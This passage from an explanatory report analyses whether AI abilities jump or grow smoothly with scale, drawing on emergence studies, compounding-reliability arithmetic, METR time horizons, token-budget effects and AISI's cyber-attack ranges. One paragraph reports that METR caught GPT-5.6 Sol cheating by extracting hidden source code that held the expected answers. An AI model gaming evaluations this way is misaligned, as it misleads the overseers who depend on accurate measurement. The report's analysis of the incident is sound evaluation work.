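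Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with two of Alibaba's existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then retrained the models on news articles mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture.

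When MMLU questions made up 5% of the retraining data, nearly all runs of the smaller model scored close to zero. At 10%, the runs split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better. The larger model did so consistently with 10% MMLU data. Zhao and colleagues also measured the smaller model's loss on the MMLU questions at the 10% mixture. The runs again split into two groups, and a statistical test showed that the split was unlikely to be due to chance. The runs' general training loss showed no split.

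In the Qwen experiment, the groups differed mostly in whether a model gave a valid answer at all, because the models that scored near zero had failed to learn the format of a multiple-choice answer. It is unclear how far results from a partly erased model apply to one trained normally.

The addition results are more informative because they show that an average over many runs can change gradually even when each model either has a skill or lacks it. In such cases, a forecaster can at best give the odds that the next model will have the skill. A developer who can afford only one very large run may or may not get a model that has it, though luck should matter less once the model is well past the size at which nearly every run succeeds.

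### Why multiple-choice results stay hard to predict

Luck is one obstacle to prediction. Another is that a model's score on a multiple-choice test may not rise smoothly, even when its probability of giving the correct answer does.

Rylan Schaeffer, who led the 2023 critique, returned to this problem with a different group in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They tested five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured the correlation between score and training compute across the models in a family. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together perfectly.

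They began with the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard science questions, this correlated with compute at above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. But a multiple-choice test depends on how the correct answer compares with the other options on offer:

share of correct option = p(correct option) / sum of p over all options

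After this adjustment, only about 40% of the questions still had a correlation above 0.75. Switching to the Brier score did not help, and accuracy was worse.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the correct one a probability of 2% and the wrong one 1%. (The remaining 97% goes to other things it might have written.) The correct option has 67% of the two options' combined probability, so the model gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 4% and the wrong one 5%. It is twice as likely as the first model to produce the correct answer, but the correct option's share has fallen to 44%, so it gets the question wrong. To predict accuracy, a forecaster would need to know how the probability of each wrong option changes with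 scale. Schaeffer and colleagues think forecasters might be able to find regular trends for wrong options too.

So even where the Brier score makes a jump disappear, the curve may still be hard to extrapolate.

The problem looks less serious for a whole benchmark than for a single question, because some of the irregularities cancel out. Du and colleagues found that average results on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, tracked pre-training loss almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of −0.996 (negative because a lower loss is better). On MMLU, which has the flat stretch, the correlation was −0.804. Overall averages are therefore the easiest to forecast, while forecasting one particular ability is closer to forecasting a single question.

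### Are these abilities all one ability?

Many of the tests in this dispute put a few solved examples in the prompt. Learning a task from such examples, without any change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning. The dozens of abilities that seemed to emerge separately might all reflect this one general skill.

*Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?*, by Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, raises the possibility that apparently new abilities come from a model's use of examples in its prompt. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) summarise this view, in which larger models become predictably better at using such examples and benefit more from instruction tuning (further training in following instructions). If this is right, a jump on a new test is less alarming, because the model is applying a familiar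 skill to another task rather than acquiring a new one.

The test format doesn't seem to fully explain why MMLU scores improve late. Du and colleagues tested the same models on MMLU and RACE, a reading test. Both tests were multiple choice, with solved examples in the prompts. RACE scores improved from the start, but MMLU scores stayed at chance until the loss reached 2.2. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU is harder because it requires knowledge that the prompt doesn't supply.

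In-context learning may also begin abruptly. In the Pythia experiments, models suddenly acquired one of its simplest forms, the repetition task. But they did so at 160 million parameters or fewer, so acquiring this basic skill can't explain the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic at 13 billion.

Krakauer and colleagues object that AI researchers use the word "emergence" too loosely. In complexity science, a property emerges when a system becomes organised in a way that permits a new and simpler description. For example, a few quantities such as mass and pressure are enough to predict a river's flow without tracking every molecule. The change doesn't have to be sudden, so on this view neither a jump nor a smooth curve on a benchmark shows whether emergence has occurred. Researchers would have to look inside the network for a new and more compact way of representing the problem.

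Havlík agrees that arguments about metrics, loss thresholds and in-context learning miss the point, but he thinks neural networks do have emergent properties of the kind found in physics and biology. Neither paper relies on a new experiment comparing models of different sizes. Their disagreement affects what to call a jump, but not when a forecaster should expect one.

### What is known about frontier models

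None of these experiments has shown its effect on a frontier model. The largest model that Du and colleagues trained has 32 billion parameters, fewer than a fifth as many as GPT-3. The experiments with repeated runs used much smaller models.

The main obstacle is access. Du and colleagues could not look for their tipping point in Meta's LLaMA models because Meta had not released the intermediate checkpoints. A company could repeat their test on its own checkpoints at little expense, but repeating a frontier training run from dozens of random seeds would not be feasible.

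Pre-training loss may also be a less reliable guide to the abilities of a finished product than to those of the models in these studies. Du and colleagues note that instruction tuning can raise scores on MMLU and GSM8K. A company could therefore move a model past a threshold after pre-training, and a graph of pre-training loss would not show it.

### When only an exact answer is useful

Neither of the other two claims implies that change is gradual for the user. Wei's example of the chatbot and the sum showed that a nearly correct answer can be worthless, depending on what the user plans to do with it.

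A company might want to run a 500-token program without anyone checking it. One model makes ten mistakes writing it, a better model makes one, and a third makes none. Most of the drop in mistakes came with the second model. But if a single mistake stops the program from running, the first two models are equally useless to the company and the third does the whole job, so usefulness jumps no matter how smooth the metric is.

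A programmer who planned to check the code anyway, however, would already have saved most of the work with the second model, because fixing one mistake takes much less time than fixing ten.

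## How can a small gain in reliability make whole tasks possible?

A program that nobody will check has to be correct throughout, and many longer tasks similarly depend on getting every part right. To fix a bug in a large program, a model may have to find the right file, understand it, change it, run the tests and deal with any problems they reveal. If one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, a small gain in reliability at each step can determine whether the model ever completes the task.

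### The arithmetic of long tasks

The formula that Schaeffer and colleagues applied to short answers also works for a task of n steps, provided that the steps are independent and the model cannot recover from a mistake. If it gets each step right with probability p:

chance of finishing = p^n

A small gain in reliability matters much more over many steps than over a few tokens. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it finishes the task 90% of the time.

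The formula also gives the longest task that a model can do at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^n equal to s and taking logarithms gives:

longest task = ln(s) / ln(p) steps

| Success per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
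| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

For a reliable model, the 50% length is close to 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it removes nine errors in ten and so makes the 50% length ten times as long. Raising it from 50% to 60% adds ten percentage points but extends the 50% length only from 1 step to 1.4.

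*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without error. To have the same chance on a task twice as long, it needs about 99.5% accuracy per step. The next doubling requires about 99.75%, and the one after that about 99.87%. On a test of single steps, each gain is about half the size of the last, even though the model can do tasks twice as long each time.

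### An experiment on long, simple tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail at long tasks even when given exact instructions. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

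The models came from two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and had 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. A model with a constant 99% accuracy would have had about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without one. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, although their accuracy on the first turn was nearly the same.

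The formula overestimated how long the models would last because their accuracy fell as the task went on. Two possible causes were the growing length of the text a model had to handle and the model's own earlier mistakes in that text. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

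Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more errors to the history. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its history contains its own earlier ones. They suggest this happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors will probably contain more. Length alone barely reduced the accuracy of very large models, but errors in the history still did.

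Prompting ordinary models to reason in writing before they answered did not remove the effect. It disappeared only in Qwen3's reasoning versions, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, training that rewards good results. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models did not refer back to their earlier answers in their reasoning.

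Reasoning also let models complete many more steps in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, could add more than 100. With a success rate of at least 80%, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 steps and GPT-5 completed 2,176. If each model's accuracy were constant across steps, these lengths would imply about 99.95% per step for Claude and 99.99% for GPT-5, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points would account for a fivefold difference in length.

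Adding numbers is much simpler than real work, in which a plan may have to change and a mistake may be easy to undo. The experiment also gave no credit to a model that corrected itself. But it shows that a model can have every skill a long task requires and still not be reliable enough to complete it. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one in a simulated online shop.

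### How METR measures the length of a task

Most jobs don't divide neatly into equal steps. METR's time horizon therefore uses skilled-human working time instead. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR times people on a set of tasks and runs each model about eight times on each one. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the logarithm of the human time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

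Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the formula gives a success rate of one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is measured in human time, so a model with a one-hour horizon may finish an hour's task in minutes. It can't necessarily do everything a person can do in an hour.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays an account of it from The Information, a technology news site.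 According to that second-hand account, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 22 times o3's horizon.

METR's older tasks were too short to measure such models well. They took humans from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate drops to half has to be estimated by extending the fitted curve beyond them. The November update adds much longer tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes their human times as estimates.

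Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR concluded that the horizon it measured depended heavily on how it detected and treated runs in which the model cheated.

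A horizon of a week also applies only to the kind of task METR used to measure it. According to Newsroom America, the update includes some tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on those. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Perhaps a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The 50% horizon would then be the model's half-life:

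chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a model with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. When the horizon doubles, the chance of success on any task rises to its square root. Five doublings would raise the chance of success on one task from 0.4% to 6%, 25%, 50%, 71% and then 84%.

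At one doubling every 3.6 months, success at whole tasks rises from 6% to 71% in about 11 months. Under this model, a steady improvement in reliability produces a fast but not instantaneous rise in success. Two successive AI models would differ as sharply as 6% and 71% only if the newer one were three doublings ahead.

The half-life model also predicts how long users must wait for higher reliability. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. With the seven-month doubling time of 2025, Ord calculated that models would reach 80% success on a task of a given length about one year after reaching 50%, and 99% about four years after. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, these delays shrink to about six months and 22 months.

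Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that allowed the failure rate to change during a task. It used a standard formula called the Weibull curve:

chance of success = e^(−(t/c)^k)

The constant c sets the timescale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the failure rate declines as the task goes on. Estimates of k for AI models clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. With k below 1, an AI model succeeds more often than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, and less often on shorter ones.

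The choice of curve matters a great deal to anyone who needs high reliability. The table shows what three curves imply for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The column for METR's formula uses β = 1, which makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, the ratio METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's formula, β = 1 | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
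|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 4.4 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 24 minutes | 2 minutes |

METR's formula fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data. He calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" and notes that much useful work requires 99% reliability.

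### Why a success curve can mislead

OpenAI's data on its own research show the same slow decline in success as tasks get longer. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on their own at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. If the agents failed at a constant rate throughout a task, doubling its length would have cut the success rate from 46% to about 21%.

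Agents may only seem to become less likely to fail as they work, because averaging over easy and hard tasks can make a constant failure rate look like a declining one. The tasks do differ in difficulty. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and a model has a half-life of eight hours on the easy tasks and one hour on the hard ones. It will succeed at 55% of two-hour tasks and 38% of four-hour tasks. If its failure rate were the same on all tasks, a 55% success rate at two hours would imply 30% at four. The failure rate is constant within each task, but the average success rate falls more slowly than this because nearly all the longer tasks the model completes are easy ones.

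Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves, however precisely measured, cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during each task. Running a model repeatedly on the same task provides some of the missing information. If each task has its own constant failure rate, the chance of four successes in a row on a one-hour task equals the chance of one success on a four-hour task with the same failure rate. The horizon for four successes in a row should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary horizon.

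Merlet Echavarría, whose results Zhao cites, found that it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter in two releases of METR's data. Repeated runs of the same task had more similar results than a constant failure rate would allow. In Zhao's model, this similarity suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, as it did in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues.

Zhao's estimates did not support a declining rate for any model. In the older release, they favoured a rising rate for the five strongest models. In the newer one, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on. The agreement between runs could also have another explanation, which is that tasks that take people longer become disproportionately harder for AI. Zhao says that testing this would require experiments on the same task at several lengths. Zhao also discloses that AI assistants did much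 of the mathematical derivation.

The gap in the data at high reliability matters more to forecasters than the direction of the failure rate. They can't tell from a 50% horizon when a model will be able to do a task 99% of the time.

### Repairs, hard steps and missing skills

The compounding formula assumes that a mistake is final. But an agent (a model that takes actions using tools) can often run its code, read the error message and try again. If it catches and repairs a share r of its mistakes, the error rate that matters is:

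unrepaired errors per step = (1 − p)(1 − r)

If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but learns to repair nine in ten of those mistakes without causing new problems, its effective error rate falls to 0.1%. Its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. It still makes as many mistakes as before, so a test of single steps that allows no second try would not detect the improvement.

Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. The ability to repair mistakes might also explain why people's success rate falls more slowly than AI agents' as tasks get longer. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. If their chance of failing were the same in every minute of work, their success rate at 12 hours would be 0.4%.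 (Ord's paper gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of squaring it.) Ord suggests both the repair of mistakes and a mixture of more and less able people as causes.

The formula also treats every step as equally difficult. Suppose a model gets 99 of a task's 100 steps right 99.99% of the time, but succeeds at the remaining step only 1% of the time. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, but it finishes the task 1% of the time instead of the 37% given by the formula. Making the 99 easy steps perfect would hardly help. If the next model succeeds at the hard step 90% of the time, average accuracy rises to 99.9% and success at the whole task from 1% to 89%.

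The average therefore rises by the same amount as in the basic example, but the effect on the whole task is much more abrupt. The effect is also harder to predict, because a forecaster has to know which step is blocking the model and when a model will learn that step.

Both kinds of failure occur in practice. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. But the gap between 79% and 25% in OpenAI's figures suggests that the kind of work can matter as much as its length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that work inside AI companies is much messier than METR's tasks. It estimates that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

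### One success or every success

A model that fails most of the time can still be useful if its user can try again. Suppose that it succeeds with probability q on each try, that the tries are independent, and that a checker can recognise a success. A checker could be a set of tests for a program or a computer system that verifies mathematical proofs. With k tries:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)^k

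Some uses require every try to succeed. A company that lets an agent process ten payments without supervision wants all ten to be right:

chance that every try succeeds = q^k

| Success per try | At least one success in 10 | All 10 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | almost 0% |
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 35% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 90% |

An AI system must succeed 21% of the time to have a 90% chance of at least one success in ten tries, and 99% of the time to have the same chance of succeeding in all ten. Under the half-life model, the tasks on which a system succeeds 21% of the time are about 150 times as long as those on which it succeeds 99% of the time. The same system can therefore be reliable enough for someone who needs one success, such as an attacker trying to enter a network, and far too unreliable for someone who needs every attempt to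 succeed.

More tries help much less if a model fails because it lacks a skill. If a model always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest, its average success rate is 50% whether it gets one try at each task or a hundred. METR's data lie between this case and one in which runs succeed or fail completely independently of each other. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that a model's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% or so they would have expected if the runs had been independent.

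### How token budgets change measured ability

Repairs and repeated attempts use tokens. The token budget limits how much text a model can read and write during a task, so a tester who sets it too low may record a failure only because the model ran out of tokens.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with five attempts at each task under each set of conditions. They raised token budgets well above usual levels, let models summarise their earlier work when the text became too long, and allowed up to 999 answers per attempt.

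| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised budget, in tokens | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
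| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because testers already use large budgets for them. The usual budget for HealthBench is small, but raising it more than 600-fold made almost no difference.

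On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while the later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. A test with a small budget can therefore make an old model and a new one look more alike than they are. On a set of short hacking exercises, all ten models AISI tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues also tested how much feedback helps. In one version of the experiment, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was correct. In the other, it received only an acknowledgement. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting more than once added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16 points with feedback and 13 without.

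Even the gains without feedback depend on someone being able to pick out the right answer, because a model received credit if any of its submissions was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

### Consistency and average success

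A model that succeeds every time on half of its tasks has the same average success rate as one that succeeds half the time on all of them. To separate these cases, McFadyen and colleagues divided the progress between generations of models into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts. Reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs to solve them.

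Reach increased with newer models on all six benchmarks in this analysis, including the hacking exercises, so newer models could do some tasks that older models could not. Reliability increased on every benchmark except HealthBench, which means newer models also succeeded more often on tasks that were already within reach. Efficiency clearly improved on only four. On the hacking exercises and FrontierMath, the gains in reach and reliability were concentrated on the harder tasks.

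*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency separately from accuracy and divides it into three kinds. Outcome consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Trajectory consistency is whether it takes similar actions in a similar order, which matters to anyone who audits its work. Resource consistency is whether it uses a similar amount of computing power and money each time.

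An agent can have high outcome consistency and a low success rate, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Consistency is useful because it makes failures predictable. If an agent with a 70% success rate always fails on the same three tasks in ten, a company can learn to give those to a person and let the agent do the other seven alone. If the failures could occur on any task, somebody has to check all ten, and the agent is worth using only if checking costs less than doing the work.

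## What happened when AI systems first completed whole simulated cyber-attacks?

AISI's simulated attacks can test this arithmetic on real models, because AISI counts how many steps a model completes as well as whether it finishes. AISI started with two cyber ranges. The Last Ones is the 32-step attack on a company network that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the model starts with access to the network, and nobody is defending the network.

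AISI's paper on the two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each generation outperformed the one before it at the same token budget. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens also brought gains of up to 59%, and the person running the attack needed no special skill to get them.

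### From no completions to six in ten

None of these seven models finished The Last Ones. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of them, averaged 16 steps over ten runs, but its best run came close to finishing. That run reached step 28, according to *How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis published in May 2026.

Mythos Preview then averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of 10 runs. It failed to complete Cooling Tower, but AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the range's ordinary office computing sections, so the test didn't measure what it could do beyond them.

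AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

The improvement from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 could easily be luck. If the two checkpoints had the same true success rate, a gap at least that large would appear more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower completions are better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger, because they came on a second range and Epoch AI rated it well above the older checkpoint on other tests.

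### Do the first completions require a jump in ability?

Suppose that each run ends at the first step the model gets wrong, and that the model has the same chance p of getting each step right. The chance of completing at least one step is p, the chance of completing at least two is p², and so on. Adding these up gives the average number of steps completed:

average steps = p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

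The chance of finishing is p³², as in the compounding formula. We can therefore work out p from the average number of steps completed, then use it to calculate how often the model should finish.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed | 16 | 22 |
| Success per step that gives this average | 95.3% | 97.6% |
| Implied chance of finishing | 22% | 46% |
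| Runs that finished | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Chance of so few finishing, or fewer | 9% | 25% |

On these assumptions, Opus 4.6 could already finish the attack about one time in five, and AISI happened to see ten failures in a row, which is only somewhat unlikely. Mythos Preview made about half as many errors per step, which would double the chance of finishing. The number of completions could therefore rise from none to three without the newer model gaining any new ability.

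However, both models did worse than the calculation predicts. Under its assumptions, the chance of both falling so far short is about 2%, so those assumptions probably exaggerate how often a model finishes. One likely reason is that the later steps are harder than the earlier ones. In that case, Opus 4.6's chance of finishing was below 22%, and it may have failed at an obstacle near the end that Mythos Preview could sometimes get past.

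Ten runs of each model aren't enough to settle this. Even if both models had the same chance of finishing, Mythos Preview would have accounted for all three completions about 11% of the time. The models' average step counts differed by only six, and under the first-failure assumption, results vary so much that an average over ten runs has a standard error of about 3.6 steps.

Real agents can also recover from a failed step. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so some of its runs probably ended because it ran out of tokens rather than because of an unrecoverable mistake. A token limit can also cause the same sharp change, because a model that makes slightly more progress per token can finish the attack when another model would run out a few steps from the end. Opus 4.6 might have finished some runs with a higher limit.

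### How AISI measures cyber time horizons

A range only measures performance on one attack, so AISI tracks hacking ability over time with a larger set of short, self-contained exercises. It calculates time horizons from them, much as METR does for software. AISI's figures are for 80% reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the exercises and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per exercise, which is low by current standards. This keeps results comparable between old and new models but understates what the new ones can do.

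AISI has had to revise the trend more than once:

- In November 2025, it estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of about 2.8 in a year.
- In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That is a factor of about 5.9 in a year.
- Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out well above both trend lines. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

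The February estimate doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out any single model still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's results on software tasks. In December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that the strongest models released since February were improving even faster.

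It is hard to say how much faster, because the exercises had become too easy. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded at all six every time, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time at five of them, and also at the sixth once AISI removed the limit. As a result, the upper ends of the two models' estimates are very uncertain.

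Progress on The Last Ones appears to have been faster than the February trend would predict. Under the first-failure assumption, halving the error rate doubles the length of attack that a model can finish. At the trend's rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview should have taken about four and a half months, but it took two. The averages are uncertain, so this comparison is only rough. Gradual improvement can explain the completions, but it would have to have been fast.

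### How far ahead of trend was Mythos Preview?

Other estimates range from less than one month to seven or more, partly because they measure different things.

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Months ahead of trend | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About fifteen cyber benchmarks | 7 | 3 to 13 (90% interval) |
| *How good is Mythos?* | Cyber tests public by early May | 0.75 | 2.6 at the 90th percentile |
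| *How good is Mythos?* | General ability, on Epoch's benchmarks | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| *How good is Mythos?* | General ability, with some benchmarks changed | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Anthropic's index, as read in *How good is Mythos?* | General ability, Anthropic's models only | 5 to 7 | not given |

The two cyber estimates differ on which model was further ahead. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead, slightly more than Mythos Preview. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months, but concludes that Mythos Preview was much better.

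Part of the explanation is that people were testing different versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI distinguishes an early checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, from the much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. The May analysis relied on AISI's first results, in which Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones 3 times in 10 and never completed Cooling Tower. It also used a Microsoft test on which, according to Epoch AI, only the early checkpoint had a score.

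Several tests were also nearly saturated, meaning that models already scored close to the maximum. The May analysis treats CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 known software flaws, as its strongest evidence against a large jump. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, both roughly on trend. But about 5% of the problems have descriptions too vague to identify the right flaw, and Epoch AI suspects that the highest achievable score is below the 95% this implies. The similar scores may therefore hide a large difference in ability.

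Harder benchmarks came out after the May analysis. Two of them, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, and Mythos Preview did much better on them than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI says much of the jump in its index comes from these two benchmarks, together with AISI's ranges and a set of exercises by Anthropic.

How the test results are combined also matters. For each benchmark, the May analysis fits a trend to the best earlier scores, after a transformation that turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. It then calculates how many months ahead of each trend the new model is and takes the median. The median shows what happened on a typical test but isn't affected by the size of any jump on a minority of tests. For example, if a model is 0, 0, 1, 8 and 10 months ahead on five tests, the median is 1 month. That would be a poor summary of the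 model's improvement if the three low results came from saturated tests.

A saturated test has little influence on Epoch AI's index because the test's S-shaped curve is almost flat near the top. The index therefore gives more weight to harder benchmarks, but this makes the estimate depend heavily on a few new tests that not many models have taken. The interval of 3 to 13 months reflects some of the resulting uncertainty.

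The Last Ones is weaker evidence for this argument than its fame suggests. The May analysis could not fit a trend to the number of completions, because every earlier model had zero, or to each model's best run, because AISI had tested most of the older models with fewer tokens or fewer attempts. It found Mythos Preview slightly ahead of trend on the average number of steps completed, but that trend was based on only a handful of models.

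The May analysis notes that it dated Mythos Preview by its announcement, when only selected partners could use it, but dated other models by their general release. If developers usually have a model for some weeks before releasing it, this makes Mythos Preview look early relative to the others. GPT-5.5 cost a quarter to a fifth as much per token as Mythos Preview, so a comparison at equal cost would favour GPT-5.5 more than AISI's comparison at equal token budgets.

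Epoch AI's estimate is the better supported of the two for the version that Anthropic's partners received, because it includes that version and uses tests on which scores could still rise. But it applies mainly to the skill of exploiting known flaws. Finding new flaws is a separate skill, and no unsaturated public benchmark tested it on source code. Companies with access to Mythos Preview reported serious flaws in much greater numbers in the months after its launch, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

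#### Estimates for general ability

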